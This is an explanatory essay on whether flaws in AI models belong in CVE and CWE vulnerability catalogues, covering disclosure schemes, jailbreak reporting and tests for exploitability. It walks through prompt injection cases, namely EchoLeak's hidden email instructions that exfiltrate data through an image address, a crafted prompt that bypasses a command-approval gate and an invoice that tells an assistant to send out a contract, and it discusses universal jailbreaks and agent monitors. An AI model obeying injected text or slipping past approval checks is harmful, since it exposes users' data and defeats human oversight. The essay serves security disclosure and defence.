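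CWE-1434 covers settings such as temperature, which controls how random a model's choice of each word is. Operators can usually change these settings without touching the weights, so the fault lies in the configuration. MITRE's *CWE-1434* allows analysts to match vulnerabilities to the entry, but CVE Find's *CWE-1434 Detail* (2025) reports that CVE contained no clear examples as of CWE version 4.18. MITRE suspects that such cases are under-reported because people describe the damage rather than the setting that caused it, and because outside researchers often cannot see the settings. That is plausible, but unsafe settings may also be a rare cause of vulnerabilities.

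None of the four entries directly covers poisoned training data, stolen models or the recovery of private training data, all of which were on the list that Spring and colleagues used in 2020.

### The AI collection and CWE 5.0

In version 4.20 of CWE, MITRE published its collection of AI entries as CWE-1448, which it calls a view. The view contains 17 weaknesses, all of which already existed, since MITRE added no new ones in that release. Four are specific to AI, and the rest are ordinary software weaknesses, such as failing to check whether a user has permission to do something.

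Some of these older entries fit AI products well. "Excessive agency", a common name for giving an AI system more power than it needs, appears as another term for CWE-250, which covers programs that run with unnecessary privileges. Unsafe loading of pickle files falls under CWE-502, which covers reading data from untrusted sources. MITRE notes that many public reports of AI vulnerabilities involve weaknesses found in most kinds of software. This is good evidence that the existing scheme works for the code around a model, but NVIDIA would agree with that.

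The collection has two groups, one for weaknesses unique to AI (CWE-1446) and one for general weaknesses that also appear in AI products (CWE-1447). CWE's guidance is to consider which group a flaw belongs to before matching it to an entry. Yet MITRE places CWE-1426, CWE-1427 and CWE-1434 in both groups, and CWE-1039 is the only entry listed just in the group for weaknesses unique to AI.

MITRE also acknowledges that, as of CWE version 4.20, it was "still difficult to distinguish common AI/ML related attacks from the underlying weaknesses", despite many discussions in CWE's AI Working Group. Attack and weakness are easy to separate for SQL injection, but calling a model "jailbreakable" only restates that jailbreaks work on it. A useful entry would have to identify the mistake that makes jailbreaks work. MITRE says recent research has concentrated on attacks and on how AI systems are built,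 and that the industry's work on weaknesses is at an early stage.

CWE 5.0 followed in October with 16 new weaknesses, but for AI the new format of the entries may matter more than any single addition. Authors can now use phases of AI development to record when a weakness arises, how to detect it and when to apply a remedy. Previously, MITRE had only the phases of conventional software to choose from, so in CWE-1427 it filed inadequate training under "Implementation" and fine-tuning, a later round of training, under "System Configuration".

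The new format also has a field for the dimensions MITRE uses to measure how specific an entry is. Writers can record the dimensions on which two related entries differ, and mark entries that overlap. For example, they could state whether an entry on jailbreaking differs from CWE-1427 in the behaviour or in the source of the text. Somebody still has to write the entry, but these fields make it easier to describe a model flaw precisely.

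MITRE intends to keep AI within the common scheme. According to MITRE's *CWE Community WGs & SIGs*, the AI Working Group exists to find and fill gaps in CWE's coverage of AI. In September 2026, MITRE announced a group to improve how CWE defines weaknesses across software, hardware and AI.

### When model behaviour was treated as a vulnerability

The CVE catalogue already includes at least one flaw that a supplier fixed by changing a model. CVE-2019-8760 concerns Face ID, which unlocks Apple devices by recognising the owner's face. Spring and colleagues report that Apple fixed the flaw by "improving Face ID machine learning models", although the company released few details. Face ID controls access to a device, so a wrong identification directly breaks an access rule. Apple supplied both the model and the software around it, so nobody needed to decide which was "the product".

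CVE-2019-20634 involves a model whose output helped attackers evade it. Proofpoint Email Protection, a commercial filter, put its scores in email headers. An attacker could collect these scores, train a copy of the classifier and use the copy to write malicious emails that would score well. The identifier is for Proofpoint's product, and the company could make the attack harder without retraining the classifier by hiding the scores. NVIDIA recommends the same kind of remedy for weight extraction. The two cases show that an identifier for a product can cover a flaw in its model, in the surrounding software or in both.

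CERT/CC's *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (April 2025) warned of two jailbreak methods that worked on services from several suppliers with almost the same wording. CERT/CC listed eight affected services for one method and seven for the other, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. It contacted the suppliers before publishing, as it would for a conventional vulnerability, and reported that various suppliers had changed their services to block the methods. The note lists no CVE identifier.

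CERT/CC called the services vulnerable in the note's title but referred to a "systemic weakness" in the text. It rated the jailbreaks as "low severity on their own" but warned that the risk was greater because they worked on so many services. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, replied that one of them was a traditional jailbreak and not an "architectural-level vulnerability". It added that its model had invented the hidden instructions it appeared to reveal, so no information had leaked. The note shows that security teams can coordinate a response to a model-level flaw through their usual channels, even if they don't agree on what to call it.

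### Whether the entries cover flaws in models

Under MITRE's reasoning about behaviour, a flaw in a trained model can count as a weakness, but three of its four AI entries describe software that uses a model. A company that publishes only a file of weights does not build prompts or check outputs. If every jailbreak works on its model, CWE-1426 would apply to the applications that use the model's output without checking it, and CWE-1427 would not fit the company's own mistake well.

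This matters more for a bank that bought its model from another company than for a company that supplies the whole system and can either retrain the model or add a filter. The bank can record its failure to check the answer about cheque forgery, but the model's developer has no specific entry for the failure in training, so to that extent the current entries place the flaw in the bank's system instead of the model.

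It is sometimes reasonable to attribute a weakness to the program that uses a dangerous component. CWE-242 covers programs that call an inherently dangerous function, such as `gets` in C, which reads input without limiting its length and can therefore overwrite other parts of memory. The programmer is at fault because safer functions are available, but application developers have no comparably safe model to choose instead. CWE-1426 can help them limit the damage, but an entry addressed only to them gives little guidance to the people who train models.

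Jailbreakability is the clearest gap. MITRE warns analysts that CWE-1427 may be the wrong entry when the main problem is jailbreaking, but none of the 17 weaknesses in the April collection is specifically about it. CWE-1426 comes closest, since a forbidden answer can violate a content policy, but it is labeled as discouraged, so analysts may have to use a pillar or class instead.

CWE could still include such a flaw. A new entry might describe a model whose safety training covers too few ways of phrasing a forbidden request, list training as the phase where the mistake arises, and recommend more varied examples. Version 5.0 has fields for all of this. But before MITRE could write a useful entry, researchers would need to show that narrow training is a distinct cause of jailbreaks and that developers can detect and reduce it.

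## The case for a separate scheme for AI flaws

A CWE entry on narrow safety training would still describe a mistake that attackers exploit, and many AI failures involve no attacker. *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of lawyers who filed court papers citing cases that chatbots had invented. The lawyers, their clients and the courts suffered, but nobody had exploited anything. The chatbots may have been performing within their known error rates. Supporters of a separate scheme conclude that "vulnerability" is too narrow a word for what goes wrong in AI models.

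### Coordinated Flaw Disclosure

*Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) is the most detailed proposal for handling such failures. It defines a "flaw" as unexpected behaviour outside a model's stated intent and scope. This is narrower than the everyday meaning, because a behaviour counts only if it conflicts with what the developer has said about the model.

Developers would state the intent and scope in a model card, a document describing what a model is for and how well it performs. The intent is a statement of purpose with measurable targets where possible. For example, the developer of a malware detector might promise to miss no more than 10% of malicious files. The scope describes the model's limits, including known problems that the developer doesn't expect to fix within a year. The developer of a bare language model could exclude prompt injection from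 the scope. If a product combines a model with filters, the card would have to cover the whole system.

Suppose the card for the bank's assistant promised accurate answers about account terms. A customer could then report the assistant's tendency to wrongly agree that closing an account early costs nothing. One wrong answer would rarely justify a report, because people expect models to make some mistakes. Cattell and colleagues compare this to a spam filter, where reporting one unwanted email that got through is of little use, but reporting an easy way to get any email through is very useful. They also accept that a single case is enough for some very serious failures.

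The reporter sends the developer a set of inputs and outputs, with an argument that they violate the card. The developer checks whether the samples support the argument, then whether the behaviour is within the scope and contrary to the intent. If the samples seem biased or incomplete, the developer can reject the report or ask for more data. The reporter can appeal to an independent panel, which may examine confidential data that the developer would not show the reporter. If the report succeeds, the samples are kept and rerun on later versions, since retraining can bring an old problem back.

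Much of the proposed scheme comes from the CVE process. Reporters contact the supplier first and allow time for a fix before publishing, and a catalogue called Common Flaws and Exposures would be the equivalent of CVE. In AI Village's *Coordinated Flaws Enumeration*, Cattell describes the proposal as the minimum change needed to reuse the CVE process for machine learning. The main change is that the panel would judge each product against its own card, whereas CNAs apply one definition of a vulnerability to every product.

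Cattell and colleagues call the panel a significant departure from how CNAs work, because developers would lose sole authority over reports about their own models. The departure is smaller under the current CVE rules, which already let a Root overrule a supplier.

A serious drawback of relying on model cards is that a developer who promises little has few flaws to answer for. NVIDIA's version of the CVE definition has the same problem because it emphasizes guarantees. Cattell and colleagues note that Meta published an extensive card for its Llama 2 model, while Mistral's card for a base model was too sparse for their process. As a partial remedy, they propose a "common use" clause. Once enough people use a model for some purpose, the developer would have to accept reports about that use even if the original card didn't mention it. They don't specify how many people would be enough.

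### The trial at DEF CON

The proposal had its first large trial in August 2024 at Generative Red Team 2, an event at the DEF CON hacking conference in Las Vegas. Hackers tested OLMo, an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI, together with WildGuard, a second model that screens requests and answers for harmful content. The organisers deliberately made unachievable claims in the model card and challenged the hackers to disprove them. Over two days, 495 participants submitted 200 reports and won $7,400 of the $10,000 available.

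McGregor and colleagues report that the judges sent most submissions back at the first stage. Participants often submitted a single prompt that had produced a harmful answer. One working string is enough to demonstrate SQL injection, but the judges wanted evidence that OLMo failed systematically.

The judges changed the rules twice on the first day. First, they began paying $50 for an interesting single prompt and $500 for evidence of a systematic failure. The smaller prize attracted so many jailbreaks that, by the end of the day, the judges stopped paying it for jailbreaks. One security engineer found these decisions frustrating, but he learned to gather broader evidence and eventually earned $2,350. His experience suggests that hackers can adapt to a statistical standard, though he needed several conversations with the judges.

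Another problem was working out which part of the system had failed. When WildGuard detected a harmful request, the software asked OLMo again with an added instruction to refuse, instead of blocking the answer. This made jailbreaks easier, but participants could not see it, and the judges discovered it only while processing reports. Many of the reports therefore reflected how the organisers had connected the two models, which supports NVIDIA's advice to examine the surrounding application before attributing a flaw to a model.

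A policy researcher showed that OLMo readily gave legal advice, some of it wrong or invented. OLMo's model card appeared to support this use, so the team changed the card to exclude it. McGregor and colleagues think responsible users are now much less likely to repeat the lawyers' mistake, which may be true of those who read model cards. But the change corrected the developer's promise without changing the model's behaviour, and people who follow CVE usually expect the product to be fixed.

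The event was also a weaker test of independent arbitration than Cattell and colleagues had planned, because the judges came from OLMo's own safety programme, including its partners at UL Research Institutes. Volunteers did help participants argue their cases.

### Standard reports from outside researchers

In 2025 Shayne Longpre and other researchers proposed a system for third parties to disclose flaws in general-purpose AI. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) developed this into a working reporting form in *FLARE-AI*, which defines a flaw as conditions or behaviours that allow the violation of an explicit or implicit policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects. The wording closely follows the second part of the CVE definition, but the policy no longer has to concern security, so the definition would also cover sycophancy and invented court cases.

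The first questions on the form are whether the flaw has already caused harm and whether someone with bad intentions could use it. The answers separate incidents from hazards (conditions that may lead to an incident) and security problems from other kinds. Another question identifies cases involving child sexual abuse material. The form directs people reporting these cases to specialist authorities, because even possessing the evidence may be illegal.

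Reporters can describe how they accessed the model (for instance, through a website or another company's product), what the system should have done and which groups it harmed. They can also rate severity separately for individuals and for society. Longpre and colleagues added this distinction after researchers pointed out that sycophancy might seem minor in one conversation but be severe across a population. A CVE record has no comparable place to record a small harm to many people.

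FLARE-AI is meant to work alongside CVE. For prompt injection, model extraction and data poisoning, it produces fields that CNAs can use and links causes to CWE entries. However, some of the researchers consulted doubted that an outsider could tell whether training data, user feedback or hidden instructions had caused a flaw in a closed system. FLARE-AI can send the same report to many organisations, but it doesn't store reports centrally, and somebody else has to give the flaw a public identifier.

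### The AI-CWE proposal

*Establishing Minimum Elements for Effective Vulnerability Management in AI Software* (Fazelnia, Moshtari and Mirakhorli, 2024) proposes separate AI versions of both existing catalogues, CWE and CVE. AI-CWE would list weaknesses, and a new database would assign AI-CVE identifiers to vulnerabilities. Each record would include details that CVE does not require, such as the model's architecture, the source of its training data and the root cause.

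Their sample record concerns membership inference, an attack that reveals whether a particular person's data was in a model's training set. It attributes the leak to the detailed scores that machine-learning services from Google and Amazon return for every possible answer. It suggests returning only the highest scores, rounding them, or using differential privacy, which adds noise to limit the effect of any one person's data. The first two remedies change the service, not the model, so NVIDIA could cite the same example to support assigning identifiers to applications.

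The proposed list has four broad classes:

- weak validation that lets malicious samples into the system
- poor filtering of noisy or altered data
- learning algorithms that lack resilience to crafted inputs
- inadequate privacy safeguards

These mostly describe missing defences. Saying that an algorithm lacks resilience to crafted inputs is close to saying that crafted inputs work on it, and MITRE already has this difficulty separating attacks from weaknesses. The sample entry, "Inadequate Input Filtering", also overlaps heavily with CWE-1039 and would fit easily in the existing catalogue.

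Fazelnia and colleagues have a better argument about severity. A flaw can make a model's decisions worse without exposing data or stopping the system, and CVSS gives such damage little weight. A fixed score can also become outdated as a model learns from new data. They suggest reassessing scores periodically and adding measures such as susceptibility to poisoning, but they haven't yet worked out how to compare these measures across different products.

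### A channel for reporting jailbreaks

In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, published in AI Frontiers, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) focus on jailbreaks and argue that researchers who find dangerous ones often have nowhere safe to report them. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed xAI (now SpaceXAI) about a universal jailbreak, one that works for a wide range of harmful requests. His evidence included redacted instructions for building a chemical weapon, but he received only an automated reply.

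Jailbreaks often fall outside the usual security channels. Seven vendors covered by *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025) exclude "attacks" that result from expected model behaviour. Developers that do run programmes for jailbreaks may require researchers to sign agreements that stop them publishing their findings, even after the developer fixes the flaw. It is also unclear whether these agreements allow researchers to warn another developer whose model has the same flaw.

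Barton-Cooper and Gleave want developers to accept reports all year and to publish how they grade severity. In the longer term, they propose an independent clearinghouse that would check reports, notify every affected developer and relevant government bodies, and allow a limited time for repairs. It would then publish how often jailbreaks succeeded against each model, how serious they were and how long repairs took. The full prompts could stay confidential, because a public record that let administrators test for a chemical weapons jailbreak might also let criminals use it.

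They say that developers can usually fix a jailbreak once they know about it. Google disagrees, arguing that such problems need long-term work across several disciplines. Both could be right, since a developer may block one method quickly while the model remains open to others. A clearinghouse would help track individual methods, but its records wouldn't show why new ones keep appearing.

The proposed clearinghouse follows the example of CERT/CC, which has coordinated reports about conventional software since 1988. CERT/CC has already handled two jailbreaks that affected several companies. The proposal therefore makes a good case for an independent coordinator, but a weaker one for a new catalogue.

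### What the existing AI lists classify

Security teams already use several lists specific to AI. MITRE's ATLAS, short for Adversarial Threat Landscape for Artificial-Intelligence Systems, documents the tactics that attackers use against machine-learning systems. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin and colleagues, 2026), a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), also focuses on attacks. It classifies them by the stage of the system's life at which they occur and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge.

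The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit organisation, ranks what it calls security risks for applications built on language models (OWASP, 2026). The top three are prompt injection, disclosure of sensitive information and excessive agency, according to SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*. The other seven include data and model poisoning, misinformation and the exposure of hidden context.

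Suppose a fraudster sends the bank a message with hidden instructions, and the assistant responds by revealing another customer's balance. An analyst using ATLAS or the OWASP list would most likely file this under prompt injection. An analyst using NIST's scheme would record an attack on a deployed system by someone seeking private data. None of these descriptions explains why the attack worked. The application may have given the assistant access to records it didn't need, which the bank could fix. Or the model's developer may have failed to train it to ignore instructions in customers' messages, which only the developer could fix.

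OWASP identifies causes for some of its entries. It attributes excessive agency mainly to giving a system too many functions, permissions or freedoms (Coker, 2026, *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*). This resembles a weakness, and CWE-250 already covers it. Misinformation, by contrast, is an outcome with many possible causes, such as biased data or ambiguous prompts.

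Prompt injection comes first in the ranking because practitioners worry about it most, but on incident counts alone it would not make the top ten. OWASP attributes this to security teams working hard to prevent it, so that fewer successful attacks reach public databases. Misinformation, which needs no attacker, is one of the leading risks by number of incidents, and a catalogue limited to exploitable flaws would miss many of those cases.

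### Fragmentation, cost and authority

One objection to a separate scheme is that there are too many already. The AI Vulnerability Database (AVID) assigns its own identifiers to problems with AI models. According to *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), AVID had 40 public vulnerability entries, all from 2022 and 2023. A security team that relied on such a database could easily conclude that a product had no known flaws only because nobody had recorded them.

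Longpre and colleagues agree that fragmentation is a problem. They surveyed 12 reporting systems and found that the forms had between 7 and 53 fields and used incompatible categories. They propose connecting the systems so that researchers need to write only one report. OWASP is trying something similar with a guide, described in its *Resources Library*, that links 51 AI vulnerabilities from four lists to established security frameworks. These efforts would save researchers a lot of work, but organisations that receive the same report could still give the flaw different names.

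Verifying statistical claims also takes a lot of testing. The developer of the malware detector, for example, promises that it will miss no more than 10% of malicious files. If it misses 15 out of 100 in a test, the developer can reasonably blame chance, because a detector with a true miss rate of 10% would do at least that badly about 7% of the time. If it misses 150 out of 1,000, chance is no longer a plausible explanation. But neither result is good evidence of the overall miss rate if the tester chose files that were especially likely to get through.

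The DEF CON organisers guarded against such selection by logging every prompt and answer, but spot checks still found several reports whose arguments didn't match their data. McGregor and colleagues compare judging each report to a small peer review, and the judges sometimes needed legal or other specialist advice. To reduce the work, McGregor and colleagues recommend report templates and reputation scores for participants. Cattell and colleagues also propose rerunning samples automatically.

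These measures would help with repetitive or careless reports. Rerunning a prompt can show that an answer recurs, but a person may still have to decide whether the answer is harmful, which can depend on the user's purpose or the local law. Universal jailbreaks should take less work to check, since a second researcher can test the same method on new requests.

The hardest problem is authority, because nobody has to recognise an AI-CVE identifier or a ruling by a flaw panel, while suppliers, scanners and government agencies already recognise CVE identifiers. Cattell and colleagues suggest that the panels of outside experts policymakers already propose for auditing AI could also serve as flaw panels, though they expect developers and reporters to settle most cases themselves. But some developers may prefer not to take part. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite legal scholars who warn that a company's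 record of a known risk could later help someone sue it for negligence.

Supporters of a separate scheme can reasonably argue that it needs time to develop. Cattell and colleagues point out that CWE and CVSS came several years after CVE. CWE eventually combined several competing efforts, including PLOVER and an earlier OWASP list, and today's rival AI lists might merge in the same way.

The comparison answers the complaint that researchers have not yet agreed on categories, but it doesn't solve the problem of authority. PLOVER sorted more than 1,500 CVE records, all from a catalogue that suppliers and security teams already used. AVID's 40 entries and the 200 DEF CON reports are a much smaller collection, and the judges sent back most of the DEF CON reports. CWE's history suggests that an AI scheme would first need a large set of accepted reports, which is hard to build without developers'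 cooperation.

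## What makes a flaw directly exploitable

Supporters of all three positions would want a flaw recorded if it let a stranger steal a company's files through its AI assistant, but they disagree about whether the model's part in the theft is a vulnerability or only a weakness that contributed to one. The answer depends largely on what it means to exploit a flaw directly.

The CVE definition requires that someone can exploit a flaw, but not that they can do so directly. The CVE Program's rules on default settings mention "direct exploitation" but leave the phrase undefined. A workable definition is that an attacker can use the flaw to break a security policy in a real product without first finding a further flaw. This separates into five questions:

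1. Is there an attacker distinct from the person harmed? MITRE defines an attacker as someone who tries to reach behaviour or resources outside the "control sphere" that a product intends for them. A customer who receives bad advice by accident has not met an attacker.
2. Does the attack break a security policy? The rule may be unwritten, but it has to concern who may read, change or do something.
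3. Can untrusted input reach the flaw? A bug that only a trusted administrator can trigger is of little use to an outsider.
4. Does the attack work without a second flaw? If it doesn't, the first flaw may only be a contributing weakness.
5. Is the flaw specific to an identifiable product and version?

Whether a flaw belongs to an identifiable product is a question about record-keeping, since attackers don't care what a catalogue lists. A CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) needs the answer to write a useful record.

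### One sentence in three products

Suppose a stranger sends a company an invoice that includes a sentence telling any AI system to find the latest contract and send it to an outside address. An employee then asks an AI system to summarise the invoice.

If she pastes the text into a chatbot without tools, the model may follow the stranger's instruction, but it can't access a contract or send one to anyone. At worst, she gets a useless or misleading summary.

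However, CNAs sometimes assign identifiers to flaws in chatbots that have no tools. GCVE's *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting* includes CVE-2026-4399, which Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, assigned to a flaw in a chatbot called Millie in March 2026. A user could make Millie return prohibited information by phrasing questions in a certain way. INCIBE scored the flaw 8.7 and rated the loss of confidentiality as high, although its description does not identify any confidential information that was disclosed. According to the description, outsiders could also run their own tasks at the supplier's expense, which is a more conventional harm. The record lists version 3.6.0 as both affected and fixed, so an administrator could not tell from it whether an installation was safe.

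An assistant that can read and send mail has access to the contract and a way to pass it on. But an assistant can leak data without being able to send mail, as EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711), a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, showed. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes how an outsider with no access to Copilot could email hidden instructions to an employee. When the employee later asked Copilot a question, it could retrieve the email and follow the instructions, placing internal data in the web address of an image. The employee's software would then request the image automatically, sending the data to the attacker. The flaw let data cross the boundary between the company's internal files and anyone who could email the company.

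Researchers at Aim Security reported the flaw privately, and Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May 2025, a month before publication. Microsoft found no evidence that anyone had used it in a real attack. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) lists the flaw's severity score as 9.3.

A malicious prompt could do far more damage when the agent reading it can run commands. Strands Agents Tools, an Amazon package, gives AI agents this ability through a tool that asks a person to approve commands. In versions before 0.8.0, a crafted prompt could set a parameter that bypassed the approval step, according to GCVE's copy of the record for CVE-2026-18733. An attacker could then run any command on the agent's machine. The attack crossed a boundary because text from outside could trigger commands that were supposed to need a person's approval.

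Amazon scored this flaw 8.8 under version 3.1 of CVSS and 7.5 under version 4.0. Version 4.0 has a separate field for conditions that must hold in the target before an attack can work, and Amazon marked such conditions as present.

| Question | Chatbot without tools | Microsoft 365 Copilot before the fix | Strands Agents Tools before 0.8.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker distinct from the person harmed? | Yes, but the harm is slight | Yes | Yes |
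| Security policy broken? | Probably not | Yes, outsiders may not read internal files | Yes, a person must approve commands |
| Reachable by untrusted input? | Only if the user supplies it | Yes, by email | Yes, if the agent reads outside text |
| Works without a second flaw? | No | Depends on how one counts the failed safeguards | Yes |
| Identifiable product and version? | No, many chatbots behave alike | A product but no version | Both |

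Copilot's CVE record has no version number because customers never install Copilot. GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* includes a tag for services that exist only on the supplier's servers. CVE can therefore record a flaw without listing a version for customers to avoid, so the lack of a version is a weak reason to refuse a hosted model an identifier.

The model may make the same mistake in all three products by treating a stranger's text as an instruction. The consequences depend on the surrounding software, which supports NVIDIA's advice to look at the application first. But the comparison varies only the software. A model that reliably ignored the stranger's sentence would have protected all three products, so the example doesn't show that the model played no part in the harm.

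### Which link in a chain gets the identifier

EchoLeak, a well-known prompt injection vulnerability, had to get past three safeguards: a classifier meant to detect injected instructions, a filter for outside links, and a browser rule limiting where images could come from. If the gap in each safeguard counts as a separate flaw, nobody could exploit any of them directly, and EchoLeak would fail the test for direct exploitability.

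CWE calls such cases chains, which are sequences of weaknesses in which one creates the conditions for the next. MITRE calls the earlier weakness "primary" and the later one "resultant". In CWE-680, for example, a program calculates how much memory it needs, but the result is too large for the variable that holds it and wraps round to a small number (an integer overflow). The program then reserves too little memory and writes past the end of it (a buffer overflow).

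Under a CVE Program rule that uses the same pair of mistakes as its example, CNAs should treat a buffer overflow and an integer overflow as one vulnerability if the buffer overflow occurs only when the integer overflow does. Microsoft likewise assigned a single identifier to EchoLeak. Under a neighbouring rule, CNAs should consider whether problems are independently fixable, which could have justified several identifiers. However, the repairs would not all have had the same effect. If Microsoft had repaired only the image rule, an attacker could still have stolen data when the employee clicked a link.

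A reasonable test, then, is whether an attack needs a second flaw outside the product. Copilot came with all the gaps the attack needed, so an attacker who knew about them had nothing more to find. To exploit a model on its own, an attacker would also need an application that gives the model private data and a way to send it out. By this test, the tendency to follow injected text is a weakness in the model and part of a vulnerability in Copilot.

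The case for putting the identifier on the later link is mostly practical, although MITRE describes the primary weakness as the root cause, which might suggest giving the identifier to the model. With an integer overflow, a programmer can correct the calculation, which also removes the later mistake. Prompt injection has no comparable correction. Damianakis and Psounis (2026), in *SoK*, report broad agreement that developers can contain the problem but not solve it, and OpenAI and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre have publicly stated the same view. Amazon, however, could repair its consent gate in one release. The case for the later link would weaken if developers learned to train models that reliably ignored injected text.

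Cataloguers already tend to describe the later flaw in the chain. In *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities*, Ma, Rong and colleagues (2026) examined 2,888 vulnerability records for 230 open-source AI components and found only 41 in which the attack needed a language model to work. In 20 of these, the software ran code or evaluated an expression that the model had produced. In the others, it ran the model's database queries, carried out its tool calls, or displayed or processed its output unsafely. Cataloguers recorded about two-thirds of the 41 under four ordinary weaknesses involving injection or code execution, and about half of the 41 were rated critical in severity.

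EchoLeak fits this pattern. INCIBE's copy of its record lists CWE-77, command injection, while GCVE's later copy lists CWE-74, the broader entry for injection into a downstream component. Still, Ma and colleagues' sample is weak evidence of how often models themselves should get identifiers, because they searched for flaws in open-source components, not hosted models.

The choice of link also affects the number of identifiers. According to Semgrep, the CVE Program's 2024 rules require products to share an identifier if they are vulnerable because they share code. Otherwise, or if the CNA is unsure, each product should get its own. A hundred applications that leaked data because of one model's weights would share one identifier if a CNA treated those weights as shared code, but they would get a hundred if the leaks happened because each developer had handled the model's output carelessly.

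### How often an attack has to work

SQL injection usually works every time, but a model may follow an injected sentence once and ignore it the next time. StackAware gives this variability as a reason not to track AI flaws the way CVE does. But conventional catalogues already include flaws that take luck to exploit. An attacker exploiting a race condition (CWE-362), for example, may have to try repeatedly until two operations coincide.

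Suppose an injected email has a 1% chance of working. The chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%, and in 300 attempts it is about 95%. Emails cost almost nothing to send, so an attack that works only sometimes may still be a serious threat.

This calculation assumes that the attempts are independent. A hundred identical emails to one assistant may all fail for the same reason, and the supplier may notice and block them. Attempts are closer to independent if the attacker sends one email to each of a hundred companies, but the attacker then has little control over which company loses its data.

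Damianakis and Psounis report that about 2% of the distinct submissions to two prompt injection competitions achieved their objective. This is the share of different attacks that worked, not the reliability of any one attack. Some may have worked nearly every time and most not at all. If each attempt had an independent 2% chance of success, 100 attempts would produce at least one success about 87% of the time, but an attacker who finds a reliable attack can reuse it. A tester should therefore report the success rate of the best attack found and how much searching it took.

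OpenAI's safety bug bounty programme accepts reports of prompt injection by third parties only if the behaviour is "reproducible at least 50% of the time" (OpenAI, 2026). The announcement does not specify the number of tries, which affects whether an attack qualifies. An attack with a true success rate of 40% has about a 37% chance of reaching the threshold in 10 tries, but only about a 3% chance in 100.

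A 50% threshold may be a sensible way to decide which reports to pay for, but it is too high as a general test of exploitability. An attacker who sent 69 copies of the email with a 1% success rate would be more likely than not to succeed at least once.

A better standard would depend on how many attempts an attacker can realistically make. If someone can send 300 emails unnoticed, a success rate of 1% is enough to count. If each failure alerts an administrator and the attacker gets only three tries, the same attack has about a 3% chance of succeeding, and a CNA could reasonably ask for stronger evidence. The report should state the number of successes and tries, and the model version and settings. The overall chance required is a matter of judgement, and a CNA should accept a lower one when success would give an attacker control of a machine.

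A tester needs more tries to show that a repair works than to show that an attack works. If an attack fails 100 times in a row after the repair, its true success rate could still be as high as 3%, at 95% confidence. Ruling out a rate of 1% with the same confidence takes about 300 failures in a row.

### Security whatever the model does

Repeated tests that find no working attack don't prove that none exists. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) addresses this problem with proofs that a computer can check. It covers agents that commit to a plan before they read any untrusted text. A separate program called a monitor then allows or denies each use of a tool.

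Dongol compares each agent with a reference agent that has the same plan and monitor, but whose model never obeys untrusted text. The agent is "relatively secure" if an injection lets an attacker tell apart only secrets that some input to the reference agent would also reveal. For example, Alice might authorise her assistant to send her calendar to anyone who requests a meeting. The definition allows an injected instruction to send the calendar, because an ordinary request would reveal the same information. But the assistant is not relatively secure if it also obeys an injected instruction to add her password reset code, which no ordinary request would reveal.

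Dongol's definition uses the task itself as the security policy, so it allows the ordinary reply about Alice's calendar. A simpler rule, that nothing an attacker receives may depend on private data, would reject that reply. But Dongol's definition can also allow too much. Suppose an assistant is designed to tell a stranger only whether a guess at a secret is correct. An injection that reveals the whole secret can still count as relatively secure, because for any two possible secrets, some guess would distinguish them. Dongol offers a stricter version of the definition for such cases.

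The main result is a "fence theorem". As soon as the agent reads untrusted text, the monitor must permanently withdraw every tool that an injected instruction could call. Dongol proves that any plan is then relatively secure against an attacker who sees the content and order of the agent's messages but not their timing. The proof covers every model whose injected instructions each cause a single tool call, on a schedule fixed in advance.

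Dongol also proves or refutes the security of 25 small example agents. One, which summarises email, is secure with only the inbox tool or only the tool for fetching web pages, but leaks with both. Another relies on spotlighting, a technique for marking untrusted text and telling the model not to obey it. This agent leaks however the text is marked, because a worst-case model could ignore the mark. It is secure only if one assumes that the model does not obey marked text.

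These verdicts apply to a system's plan, its monitor and an assumption about what the attacker can see, not to the model alone. The same model can be part of both a secure agent and a leaky one. This matters because the CVE Program's rule on inherited vulnerabilities depends on whether developers can use the underlying product securely. They can for agents that fit Dongol's assumptions, so each such application that leaks should have its own identifier.

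But the fence doesn't work for an assistant that must reply to an email after reading it, because that assistant can't give up the ability to send. Dongol considers having the user approve the exact content of each message instead, and proves that this is secure if the attacker can't observe timing and the model doesn't keep following injected text forever. Approving the tool in general is unsafe, because an injected instruction can use up the approval before the planned message goes out.

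Real products can also break the assumptions behind the proofs. The proofs assume that showing an answer to the user has no effect that the attacker can see, but EchoLeak's data got out through the loading of an image. They also assume that the attacker can't control the monitor, but a crafted prompt could switch off the consent gate in Strands Agents Tools. The definitions also leave out probabilities, attacks that cause damage without leaking anything, and agents whose model chooses every action as it goes along, so they can't be used to classify every case that a CNA receives.

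### A test for real products

An attack also has to work in an installation that somebody might really use. An injected sentence can take over a machine if someone connects a chatbot to its command line without a consent gate, but this reveals little about the chatbot because the installation is reckless.

The CVE Program's pilot for frontier AI companies does not allow CVE identifiers for flaws that untrusted input can reach only in unsupported or unrealistic installations. The programme suggests asking whether a vulnerable installation is "guaranteed or even likely", and whether untrusted data that reaches the flaw would cause more obvious trouble anyway. Companies must provide reproducible evidence and have a person validate each finding.

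The pilot, due for review after six months, covers flaws that AI finds in software, not flaws in AI models. It includes no guidance for CNAs on how to treat prompt injection, but its question about likely installations would be just as useful for prompt injection flaws.

An agreed test could use a named product in a supported configuration and give the tester only an outsider's access. The tester would plant the same injected text in two installations that differ only in a secret, such as the contents of a contract. If the attacker receives something different from each, and ordinary use would not reveal that difference, the injection has leaked data. Dongol's proofs that an agent leaks data take the same form, and each can serve as a concrete test. For an agent that can act, the tester would check whether a command runs without the required approval. Because a model can respond differently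 to the same input, the tester would repeat the attack and report how often it succeeded.

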